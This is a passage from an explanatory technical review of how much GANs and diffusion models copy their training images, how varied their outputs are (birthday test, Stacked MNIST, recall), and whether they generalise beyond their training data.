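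A simple GAN trained on a small dataset may fail to make good images before it starts copying. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* reports that its GANs could not learn to make good images from about 256 photographs. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) found that, on synthetic data, smaller training sets led to samples that were further from the training points and worse on the other measures. A DCGAN with too little data may likewise produce poor images and few copies. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested a DCGAN; both groups used larger and newer designs.

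These results suggest that the original bedroom generator copied little, because it was trained on 100 times as many photographs as the largest bedroom subset that Feng and colleagues tried. Their formulas are too imprecise to calculate exactly how much it copied. When they used the formula fitted to BigGAN to estimate how many bedroom images correspond to a given share of copies, the typical error was about 2.5 million images.

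### Why copying is hard to learn

GANs copy surprisingly little on large datasets, given that their objective rewards copying. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the generator has to learn to copy, with latent vectors as its training examples. To copy everywhere, it must output a training image for every latent vector in the prior, including those it did not receive during training.

Copying is difficult because each photograph needs its own region of latent space, with sharp borders between regions. The generator can learn where these regions lie only from the latent vectors it receives during training. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the difference between how well the generator copies on training vectors and on new ones can be as large as about $m_{\text{data}}/m_{\text{latent}}$, where $m_{\text{data}}$ is the number of photographs and $m_{\text{latent}}$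 is the number of training latent vectors. To guarantee copying nearly everywhere in latent space, the generator therefore needs many latent vectors per photograph. They argue that learning to draw realistic new images takes far fewer, and that the number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

They tested the idea on a toy dataset of seven regularly spaced points. They fixed a set of latent vectors in advance, instead of drawing new ones at every step, and trained the generator until it reproduced the seven points exactly on that set. Then they gave it new latent vectors.

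- With a small fixed set, the new outputs formed a single blob covering all seven points.
- With a larger set, they formed a ring.
- With about 50,000 latent vectors, they finally collapsed onto the seven points.

That is about 7,000 latent vectors per point. The paper uses a rough figure of 5,000 and estimates that a dataset of 50,000 images would need more than 100 million latent vectors.

The same figure of 5,000 gives about 15 billion latent vectors for 3 million bedroom photographs. Five passes through the photographs use only about 30 million, or one 500th of that. For 1,000 flowers, the figure gives 5 million, which an ordinary training run can easily reach. This agrees with the copying that Feng and colleagues found on small subsets, but the estimate is very rough because it applies a number from seven points in a toy network to photographs and convolutions. The theorem also shows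 only when copying can't be guaranteed, which doesn't rule copying out.

By this argument, every extra training step supplies fresh latent vectors and so gives the generator more chances to learn to copy. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest stopping early, or training for longer on a fixed and fairly small set of latent vectors. The bedroom samples produced after a single training pass are therefore less likely to be copies than the DCGAN paper's argument about small learning rates implies.

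### Leaks without copies

A generated face can resemble a real person without matching any photograph of them. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2021) tested for this with a face recognition network that could identify 8,631 people. The researchers generated about 17,000 faces, twice the number of people, and counted how often the network recognised each person. Those it recognised unusually often were probably in the generator's training data.

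The attack worked well when the training set contained few people. It did little better than guessing when the set contained 880 people with about the same number of photographs each. But people with many more photographs than the others remained vulnerable to it, even with 2,000 other people in the data.

Radford and colleagues' face collection had about 35 crops per person, so the average person was probably safe from this attack. But some people may have had far more crops than others. The generator could also reproduce a person's likeness without copying any photograph of them.

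Membership inference asks whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Nasr and colleagues ran such an attack on three kinds of GAN. They trained 256 GANs on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each photograph's discriminator score changed when it was in the training half. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the attack identified fewer than 30% of the training photographs, compared with 50% for diffusion models. The attacker needs the discriminator, which developers have no reason to publish because only the generator is needed to make images.

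The attack works because discriminators overfit. The BigGAN paper, as quoted in the forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, tested this on ImageNet. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real but only 50 to 55% of the held-out ones. The paper concluded that the discriminator memorises its training set, and that it can do so while still giving the generator a useful signal. The post points out that a discriminator that had only memorised would reject every held-out photograph and score 0%. A score near 50% suggests that its judgements of unfamiliar real photographs are close to random.

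Even if the discriminator memorizes photographs, their details don't necessarily reach the generator. On faces, latent recovery found no sign that the generator could reproduce its training images better than other images. A commenter on the forum post speculates that the discriminator keeps pushing the generator away from each photograph, which forces it to cover the space between them and learn a general model by accident.

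### How diffusion models compare

Diffusion models copy more training images than GANs do. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models and used the relative distance described above to count how many different training images had near-copies in each model's output.

| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
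| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |

The best diffusion model and the best GAN had the same FID, but the diffusion model copied twice as many images. Nasr and colleagues relate this to how the models train. A diffusion model is trained to reconstruct each training image from a noisy version, whereas a GAN's generator receives only gradients from the discriminator. They also report that better models tend to copy more, though DiffBigGAN, which had the second-best FID of the five GANs, copied fewer images than two GANs with worse scores.

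Every GAN in the comparison copied some of its training images. Even 150 images are only 0.3% of CIFAR-10, far too few to noticeably affect the median error in latent recovery. The two results are compatible because GANs trained on tens of thousands of images generalise overall but still reproduce a few of them.

Some training images are easier to copy than others. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 training images from them. They recovered 361 from a StyleGAN trained on half the data. The two sets shared 244 images, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

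They also tested deduplication, the precaution Radford and colleagues took in 2015. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retraining reduced the number of copied images from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger benefit for models trained on web-scale collections, because almost all the images they recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training data. However, Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced three images that appeared only once in its training data.

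Later systems still copied training images after their developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Many were "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training image but change part of it. A plain distance measure misses these, so Webster masked the parts that varied before comparing images.

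The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which diffusion models copied less as their training sets grew, as GANs do. The study found no significant copying in a model trained on ImageNet.

Copies are harder to find in a bedroom DCGAN because it has no text prompt. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that without a prompt, an attacker can't steer a model towards images it has memorised. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) suggests training a classifier on the model's own images and using its labels in place of prompts. For the 2015 generator, plain sampling would be a good start. Anyone with the recovered weights could generate a million bedrooms and apply the relative distance test against the 3 million LSUN photographs. One modern graphics card can manage the roughly three trillion comparisons this takes. The test would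 detect occasional copies that latent recovery can't.

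## How many different images can the generator make?

A generator can lack variety even if it doesn't copy its training images. In the latent recovery test by Webster and colleagues, the face DCGAN reconstructed real photographs poorly, so it seemed unable to produce many real faces. One way to measure a generator's variety is to estimate its support size, the number of visibly different images it can produce.

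### Why a small set of images can be enough

Arora and colleagues showed in 2017 why GAN training may not prevent a generator from producing only a small set of images. Suppose a fixed discriminator gives every image a score between 0 and 1, and 1,000 faces are picked at random from all possible faces. By a standard inequality, the chance that their average score differs from the average over all faces by more than 0.1 is at most about 1 in 240 million. Against this discriminator, a generator that outputs only those 1,000 faces therefore does almost as well as a perfect one.

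Training keeps changing the discriminator, so the small set has to pass with every discriminator that the network could become. There are infinitely many, but networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of them is enough to check. The size of that grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters $p$, while the chance that a random set of images gives any one of them away shrinks exponentially with the number of images $m$. The two balance when

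$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest gap in average score that still counts as passing, $L$ limits how fast the scores change with the parameters, and $c$ is a constant. The number of images needed therefore grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator. These images need not be training images, because the argument draws them from all possible faces. Adding training photographs doesn't remove the limit, because it comes from the discriminator's capacity.

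A discriminator of unlimited size, like the one in the 2014 theorem, would detect a generator that produces only a finite sample of images. Arora and colleagues point out that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a smooth distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, its maximum.

The bound is loose for a real DCGAN. If the bedroom discriminator mirrors the generator, it has about 17 million weights. Even without the constant, the logarithm and the division by $\epsilon^2$, the bound is then about 17 million images, over five times as many as the bedroom collection contains. A smaller set might also fool the discriminator, but the theorem doesn't establish how small it could be. The theorem also shows only that such a solution exists, not that training ever finds it.

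Later theoretical results are mixed. Yu Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proved that a GAN can in principle learn the true distribution from a manageable number of samples if its discriminators are good at telling apart the particular generators in use. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* shows that even an optimal solution of the game on the true distribution may not have learned that distribution, assuming that certain pseudorandom generators exist. These are functions that stretch a few random bits into many that no efficient test can tell from random ones.

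### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang, in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in trained networks. Nobody can look through every image a generator makes, so they used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday about half the time, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, a fairly small batch of images is likely to contain a repeat if the generator can make only a few different images.

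1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Have a program compare all the pairs and pick out the 20 most similar. A batch of 400 has 79,800 pairs.
3. Look at those 20 pairs and decide whether any of them are near-duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches and record how often a duplicate turns up.

If the generator produces $N$ different images equally often, each of the roughly $s^2/2$ pairs matches with probability $1/N$. The probability $P$ of at least one match, and the estimate of $N$ that follows from it, are

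$$P \approx 1 - e^{-s^2/2N}, \qquad N \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln\frac{1}{1-P}}$$

Arora and Zhang ran the test on a DCGAN trained on CelebA. Batches of 400 faces contained a near-duplicate pair at least half the time, and batches of 640 did so about 90% of the time. Their rule of thumb, $N \approx s^2$, gives at most 160,000 different faces. The birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000 from the first result and 89,000 from the second. The lower estimate is consistent with the first result, since a generator with 89,000 faces would produce a duplicate in 59% of batches of 400. All three estimates are below the number of training photographs, which is more than 200,000. The duplicates did not match the closest training photographs, so the generator was repeating new faces rather than copying photographs.

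Arora and colleagues had proposed training a mixture of several generators and discriminators as a remedy, but this made no visible difference here. A mixture of three DCGANs also produced repeated images in batches of about 400. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five had raised the Inception score from 7.16 to 7.72. The score is higher when a classifier recognises the images easily and the images spread over many classes.

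ALI, a GAN with an extra network that maps images back to latent vectors, did better. Its batches had to reach 1,000 faces before half of them contained a duplicate, which implies a million distinct faces by the rule of thumb and about 720,000 by the formula. But an extra network of this kind doesn't guarantee diversity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) proved that ALI's objective also has near-optimal solutions in which the generator makes only a moderate number of images and the extra network extracts little more than noise.

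The theory suggests that a larger discriminator should force more variety. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs whose discriminators differed in width by a factor of eight, and so in size by a factor of about 64. The estimated number of distinct faces each DCGAN could generate grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. The result fits the theory, but a stronger discriminator could also improve variety in other ways, such as by giving the generator more useful gradients.

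On CIFAR-10, the most similar pairs of DCGAN images were mostly shapeless blobs, so Arora and Zhang switched to a stack of GANs that made clearer images and tested each class separately. The table uses the formula to convert their batch sizes into estimates of how many different images the generator can make. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class.

| Class | Batch size with a duplicate more than half the time | Estimated number of images |
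|---|---|---|
| Car, frog | 50 | 1,800 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,200 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |

By this estimate, the generated images are more varied than the training set for most classes, but less varied for cars and frogs. The generator produced one particular car repeatedly. If that car made up 3.4% of the car samples, about half of all batches of 50 would contain it at least twice, even if every other car was unique.

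The bedroom test gave no estimate. The most similar pairs from a bedroom DCGAN were spoiled images that shared a noise pattern, which Radford and colleagues had taken as a sign of underfitting. Arora and Zhang counted 43 such images in a batch of 900, or about 5%. Once they ignored these, even the most similar pairs did not look alike. This is weak evidence that the original network makes varied images, but Arora and Zhang don't give the batch size for this search. If it was also 900, a generator with fewer than about 120,000 different rooms would probably have produced a duplicate among the clean images.

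### How far to trust the count

The result for faces depends heavily on what a person accepts as a duplicate. If a stricter judge found duplicates in only a quarter of the batches of 400, the estimate would rise from 115,000 to 278,000, more than the number of training photographs. The program that picks out the pairs can only make the estimate too high, by missing duplicates.

A control on real photographs would help, but Arora and Zhang report none. CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, so a random batch of 400 of its photographs contains about seven pairs that show the same person. Those pairs differ in pose, lighting and background, so they probably wouldn't count as near-duplicates. But if any two photographs of the same person counted as duplicates, CelebA itself would fail the test.

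*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with FaceNet, a network used to check whether two photographs show the same face. It estimated that its own model could generate about 60,000 different faces, three times the size of its training set. The earlier results it lists for comparison, 0.8 times for the DCGAN and five times for ALI, came from a person judging by a different standard.

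The same ambiguity may explain why Webster and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They call the birthday estimate crude but take it to mean that a generator's support could be "quite large" relative to its training set. They describe the estimate as a count of identities, and 89,000 identities would be eight times the number in CelebA. ALI's result would support their reading even as a count of images. For the DCGAN, Arora and Zhang's measurement is closer to a count of images, and by that count the support is smaller than the training set.

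The formula also assumes that every image is equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes. When probabilities are uneven, the test roughly estimates

$$\frac{1}{\sum_x P(x)^2}$$

which is one divided by the chance that two random images match. A few very common images can make this number tiny. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise enormously varied. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 60% of the time. They reply that such unevenness would itself be a failure of training. Pan, Niu and Zhang take a similar view and treat uneven sampling as a type of mode collapse of its own. So a low estimate does point to a fault, but it can't distinguish a generator with few images from one with a few favourites.

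The birthday test can also miss an image that the generator produces too often. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) warns that the test, like FID, is not always sensitive to collapse. If one face made up 0.1% of the samples, it would appear about 50 times in 50,000 samples, but a batch of 400 would contain it at least twice only 6% of the time.

A more basic objection is that a DCGAN's output is continuous, so it can make infinitely many images, and any finite count depends on how similar two images must be to count as the same. *GAIT* (2019), a paper on measuring diversity, automated the test with a fixed distance threshold and had to set it so that real handwritten digits gave a count of about 10, one for each digit. If images vary in 20 independent ways, halving the threshold multiplies the count by about a million. The comparison between the DCGAN and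 ALI is therefore more trustworthy than either count alone, because both were tested with the same procedure on the same data.

### Counting combinations of digits

Stacked MNIST avoids this problem because it has a known total of 1,000 digit combinations. Each image contains three digits, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, as *VEEGAN* (2017) describes. A classifier trained on ordinary digits identifies the digit in each channel, and the researchers count how many combinations the generator produces at least once.

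In that paper, a standard DCGAN produced 99 of the 1,000 combinations. It had to learn them without labels, whereas the DCGAN that did so well in the 2015 digit test had learned single digits with labels. Several later papers also report 99, but they seem to have copied the same measurement.

The count also depends on the setup. In *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), a DCGAN-like network found only about 24 combinations. With batches ten times as large it found 157, and with batches fifty times as large it still found fewer than 200. Adding the paper's loss term at the original batch size raised the count to 970. A DCGAN's exact score is therefore uncertain, but without that term the network found less than a fifth of the combinations at all three batch sizes.

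*PacGAN* (2017) got a DCGAN to produce all 1,000 with a small change. The discriminator judges two images together, both real or both generated. Two nearly identical images are then a sign that both are fake, so training pushes the generator away from repeating itself. This is close to running the birthday test during training.

The table gives results that Huang and colleagues collected in 2025. The last column, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how unevenly the generator uses the 1,000 combinations and is zero when all are equally common.

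| Model | Combinations found | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | 2.95 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 |
| Adv. DSM (adversarial loss with score matching) | 1,000 | 1.49 |
| DDGAN (diffusion and GAN combined) | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

Finding all 1,000 combinations is fairly easy. *PacGAN* generates 26,000 images, or 26 per combination on average, so a combination that appears at a tenth of its proper rate still has a 93% chance of being counted. Adv. DSM, for example, found every combination but generated them at very uneven rates. The classifier also assigns a digit to every channel, even one that contains a meaningless scribble, which can add combinations that the generator never really drew. Both effects inflate the counts, which makes the DCGAN's 99 look worse.

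Full scores on this test don't mean that GANs have overcome mode collapse in general. Barsha and Eberle still list it among the main constraints on GANs in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*.

### Recall

Photographs have no fixed list of types to count, so researchers now mostly measure coverage with recall. A program passes real and generated images through a recognition network, then draws a ball around each generated image in the network's feature space. The ball typically extends to the third-nearest generated image. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. A collapsed generator's images are crowded together, so its balls are tiny and cover few real images.

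Huang and colleagues reported these scores for R3GAN in January 2025.

| Images | R3GAN | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | StyleGAN-XL: 0.47 |
| FFHQ faces, 256 × 256 | 0.49 | StyleGAN2: 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 0.59 | BigGAN-deep: 0.48; many diffusion models: about 0.63 |

StyleGAN-XL has the lower recall on CIFAR-10 despite its slightly better FID, so FID can hide a loss of variety. GANs have nearly caught up with diffusion models.

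A recall of 0.49 does not mean that R3GAN can generate only half of all people. Some real photographs are unusual, so even a new set of real ones would score below 1. A generated image far from the rest gets a very large ball, which can cover many real images that the generator can't produce. And if the real images in the test are the training photographs, a generator that returned copies of them would score almost perfectly.

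### Why good paths and sums can hide poor coverage

Arora and Zhang list interpolation and meaningful latent directions among the tests that researchers had used mainly to rule out memorisation. Both tests examine only images made by the generator, so they cannot reveal faces that it is unable to make. If a DCGAN had learned no old faces, the paths between its young faces would still be smooth, and adding a smile vector would still make those faces smile.

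A page of samples would rarely show that a generator repeats itself. If the generator could make 89,000 different faces, a page of 100 would contain a near-duplicate pair only about 5% of the time.

Latent arithmetic can work well even when a generator can make relatively few distinct images, because combinations of attributes multiply quickly. A generator that could switch 16 attributes on and off independently, such as smiles, glasses and hair colour, would produce 65,536 different faces. That is far more control than Radford and colleagues showed in 2015, but 65,536 is only about a third of the number of photographs in CelebA.

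Low variety can make paths through latent space look smoother. Random latent vectors are far apart, so near-duplicate images in a batch come from distant points. Wang and Ponce's measurements suggest why this happens. A few latent directions accounted for nearly all the change in their DCGAN's images, so two vectors that roughly agree along those directions produce similar images even if they differ greatly along the others. The path between two such vectors is smooth because the image hardly changes along it.

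## Can the generator go beyond the variety of its training images?

A generator that covered its training set perfectly would still produce only the kinds of image in that set. Going further could mean combining features in a new way, such as showing a woman with glasses when only men wear them in the training images, or extending a feature past its training range, such as turning a head further than in any training photograph. New combinations should be easier, because the training set has examples of each feature.

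The 2015 face arithmetic tests neither ability. Radford and colleagues generated images of a woman with glasses and a smiling man, but the web photographs of 10,000 people they trained on almost certainly include both. Their turn vector has the same problem because they built it from faces that already looked left and right.

A proper test needs a training set known to contain no examples of the result. Someone could remove every woman with glasses from CelebA, train a DCGAN on the remaining images and repeat the vector arithmetic. To test range, they could remove every face turned beyond a certain angle, train on the rest and then extend the turn vector past that angle.

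### Training sets with known gaps

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) made their own training images, so they knew exactly what was missing from the training set. Most of their results come from WGAN-GP, a convolutional GAN with a gradient penalty and a different loss from DCGAN's. A variational autoencoder and versions without convolutions behaved similarly.

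The first experiments used training images that all had the same value of one attribute. When every training image contained six coloured dots, the model produced images with four to nine. When every image showed a disc with the same share of red, the generated shares formed a bell curve around that value, narrower for shares of 10% or 90% than for those in between. The disc's position hardly varied from the training value, while its size tended to be slightly too large.

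The models therefore produced values that no training image had, but this seems to be mostly imprecision. Even after training on more than 100,000 pictures of exactly six dots, the model had not learned to draw exactly six.

With two training values, the outcome depended on the distance between them. When half the training discs were 30% red and half were 90% red, the output looked like a mixture of two models, each trained on one value. With 30% and 40%, the two groups merged, and the model most often produced discs that were 35% red, a proportion absent from the training set. Because 35% lies between the two training values, the model filled a gap in the range without extending it.

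Zhao and colleagues tested whether models produce new combinations of features. They used discs that varied in size, horizontal position, vertical position and share of red, with about 2,000 possible combinations, and trained on between 10 and 400 of these, chosen at random. They did the same with images of three handwritten digits, training on between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers. Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations produced almost exactly those combinations. Models trained on about 100 produced nearly all the training combinations and many new ones.

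A combination counted as produced only if it appeared at least a tenth as often as it would if the model generated all the training combinations equally often. With 100 training combinations, that means at least once in 1,000 images, so the new combinations were more than rare accidents. Halving or doubling the number of training images gave almost identical results, so the variety of the training set mattered more than its size. Results were also almost identical for networks of 3 million and 24 million parameters.

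Another experiment used computer-drawn scenes of two solid objects and restricted one pair of shapes to about a quarter of the colour pairs. When there were 16 combinations of shape pair and colour pair in total, the model rarely drew the restricted shapes in new colour pairs, but when there were 81, it drew them in all the colour pairs almost evenly. It still drew those shapes about as often as they appeared in the training set, though it spread them over more colour pairs.

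Faces are much closer to the varied case. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no labels allow about a trillion combinations, and its 200,000 photographs show only a tiny fraction of them. If faces behave like coloured discs, a GAN trained on CelebA should often combine attributes in new ways. Some of these combinations would be mistakes, since a combination can be missing from the data because it doesn't exist in reality. For example, Zhao and colleagues point out that a model should not necessarily draw black swans.

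These tests did not include a DCGAN, because it missed too many of the training combinations. On Stacked MNIST, a DCGAN produced only 99 of the 1,000 combinations even though all of them were in its training data. If it failed to produce a combination deliberately left out of training, the reason could be the same as for the 901 it missed. New combinations from a DCGAN would still be evidence that it can go beyond its training images.

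### Moving an object along a latent direction

The range of an attribute is easier to study in photographs. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, searched without labels for latent directions that imitate simple edits such as moving the camera or changing the colour. They worked mainly with BigGAN, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

1. They generated an image from a random latent vector $z$.
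2. They edited the image with ordinary software, for example by cropping the centre and enlarging it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.
3. They adjusted a direction $w$ so that the image from $z + \alpha w$ came as close as possible to the edited one:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[\big\|G(z + \alpha w) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip along one side. The loss excluded that strip, so the generator had to fill it in. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass appeared below.

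An object detector then measured how far the edits could go. In ordinary BigGAN images, the main object's centre is usually near the middle. Steering moved its most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. Vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels, and zooms in or out by more than a factor of 8, gave unrealistic images and a sharp rise in FID. Sometimes the picture stopped changing. For example, a Persian cat grew only up to a certain size, and a pizza did not rotate at all.

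Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs set these limits. The same direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, and nearly all the fire engines in the training data are red. To check this more widely, they took 100 categories for each edit and compared how much the attribute varies in the training photographs with how far steering could move its average. The table gives the correlations for a straight direction and for a curved path learned by a small network.

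| Path | Brightness | Sideways shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All the relationships are statistically significant but loose. Laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, could be zoomed much further than robins. But squaring the correlations for the straight paths shows that the spread of the training data accounts for 8% to 35% of the differences between categories, so other influences must also matter.

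Most of these edits probably stay within the range of the training data. ImageNet contains some off-centre dogs, so steering a dog to one side makes a rare kind of picture more common without going beyond the most off-centre examples. The best counterexample is StyleGAN, which could turn faces green, a colour that its training set of natural faces does not contain. But StyleGAN has controls at each layer, which a DCGAN lacks, and those at the later layers can recolour a face without changing its shape. Progressive GAN, a closer relative of the DCGAN, was harder to steer. Its colour changes were weaker, shifts had little effect, and zooming also changed the lighting.

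Jahanian and colleagues also steered a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits. Strong edits made the digits patchy and sometimes turned one digit into another. When they added shifted, zoomed and rotated digits to the training set, the edits worked over a wider range, and training the steering direction together with the generator improved them further. This supports the link between the variety of the training data and the range of edits, but the generator is no longer going beyond its data, because the training set now includes the edited images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, none of these methods gave realistic edits with a DCGAN.

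### Rebuilding images of the wrong kind

A generator might seem to go beyond its training data if some latent input makes it reproduce a picture unlike its training images. *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) tested this with a StyleGAN trained only on human faces. For each of 25 pictures of people, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, an optimiser adjusted the generator's input for 5,000 steps to bring the output closer to the picture. The generator reproduced even the cars recognisably.

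This required a larger input than the generator normally receives. StyleGAN ordinarily uses one intermediate list of 512 numbers, $w$, at all 18 of its control points. Abdal and colleagues optimised a separate list for each point, 9,216 numbers in all. With a single list, the results were poor even for faces. The trained weights also mattered, because a network with random weights could not reproduce the pictures.

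| Picture | Remaining error (hundred thousands) | Distance from the average face's code |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.31 | 31 |
| Cat | 0.75 | 71 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 75 |
| Car | 1.39 | 83 |
| Painting | 3.53 | 104 |

The inputs that produce cars and cats lie more than twice as far from the average face's code as those that produce faces. Random sampling would almost never yield such inputs, so we can infer little from them about what the generator draws in normal use.

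Blending two such inputs gave good intermediate faces when both were for human faces, but failed when both were for cars. Blending inputs for different kinds of pictures produced outlines of human faces along the way. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers still build a face and the later layers paint over it until it is unrecognisable. They conclude that only the inputs for faces are meaningful.

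The same method reproduced a face with its nose removed, without filling in the nose. It did badly on an ordinary face shifted 140 pixels to the right, with an error of 0.78, about the same as for a cat. A generator that had learned the general idea of a face should reproduce a shifted face much better than it reproduces a cat.

Latent recovery in a DCGAN searches over only 100 numbers, so it has less freedom than a search over StyleGAN's enlarged input, and a good reconstruction would be stronger evidence. However, DCGAN recovery rebuilt real faces poorly. Even a good reconstruction would need a check that the recovered vector is typical of the prior and that nearby vectors give sensible images.

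### Training on separate halves of a dataset

Research on diffusion models has produced a more demanding test of generalisation. With a fixed sampling procedure, a diffusion model always turns the same starting noise into the same picture. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two diffusion models on sets of celebrity faces with no photograph in common, then gave both the same starting noise.

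| Faces in each training set | What the two models produced from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training faces |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training face, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new faces, unlike those in either set |

If a model's output depended on particular photographs, the two models would produce different faces, because their training sets had no photographs in common. If they produce the same new face, it came from something both sets share and from the design of the network. This test gives positive evidence that a model has learned more than individual examples, while a nearest-neighbour search can only fail to find a copy.

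Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that two models can agree in this test and still be wrong in the same way, so they define generalisation here as agreement and judge correctness separately. The test also does not show that a model can exceed the variety of its data, because two large random samples from one collection contain the same kinds of face.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that a surprisingly simple cause explains much of the agreement. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and compared the results with those of the best possible linear model. When sampling starts from strong noise, the linear model's picture is approximately

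$$x \approx \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

where $z$ is the starting noise scaled to a variance of 1, $\mu$ is the average training image, and $\Sigma$ records how the pixels vary together. The formula takes the average face and adds the noise, reshaped so that its pixels vary together as they do in photographs. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so they give almost the same picture. The full networks' pictures resembled it too.

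Simple statistics therefore guarantee part of the agreement between halves, and the linear model is the baseline to beat, but it doesn't explain everything. Across 1,000 starting noises, the theory's predictions of where two networks would disagree had a correlation of only 0.33 with the actual disagreement, and the networks disagreed much more than predicted. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), which gave the paper an honourable mention, described the consistency as having "a linear origin", which is a little stronger than these results support.

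Wang and colleagues also deliberately split the data so that the two sets differed in average or spread along one main direction of variation. Models trained on these sets agreed much less. This fits the evidence from steering, since a model trained without part of the variety does not seem to reconstruct it from the rest. A direct test would check whether each model ever produces images from the range found only in the other's training set.

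### New images from old patches

A diffusion model that solved its training objective exactly would generate only training images, so something must keep real networks, which produce new images, from reaching that solution. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute these new images to two properties of convolution. Each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input, and the same filters apply across the whole image.

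An ideal model compares the whole noisy picture with every training image and moves the picture towards the likeliest ones. As the picture gets closer to one of them, that image becomes likelier, until the picture becomes a copy of it. A convolutional model can make this comparison only patch by patch. A pixel near the top of the picture may come to match a patch from one training image, while a pixel near the bottom matches a patch from another. Because the model applies the same filters everywhere, a patch can also appear in a different place from where it was in the training image. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together but the whole picture is new.

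Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels. In a finished picture, every pixel must be black or white and match the majority colour of the 3 by 3 square around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this, because a pixel at the edge of a stripe shares its colour with six of the nine pixels. Two training images therefore permit about 2.7 million such patterns in a picture 32 pixels wide.

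The theory also predicts individual pictures. Given the same starting noise, it matched the output of trained convolutional networks with a median $r^2$ (the share of pixel variation it accounts for) of about 0.9 or higher on digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. Kamb and Ganguli had to set only the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as the noise is removed. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about 5 pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture turn into legs regardless of how many there already are.

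The median fell to 0.77 for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. A model that only copied training images would have scored 0.48.

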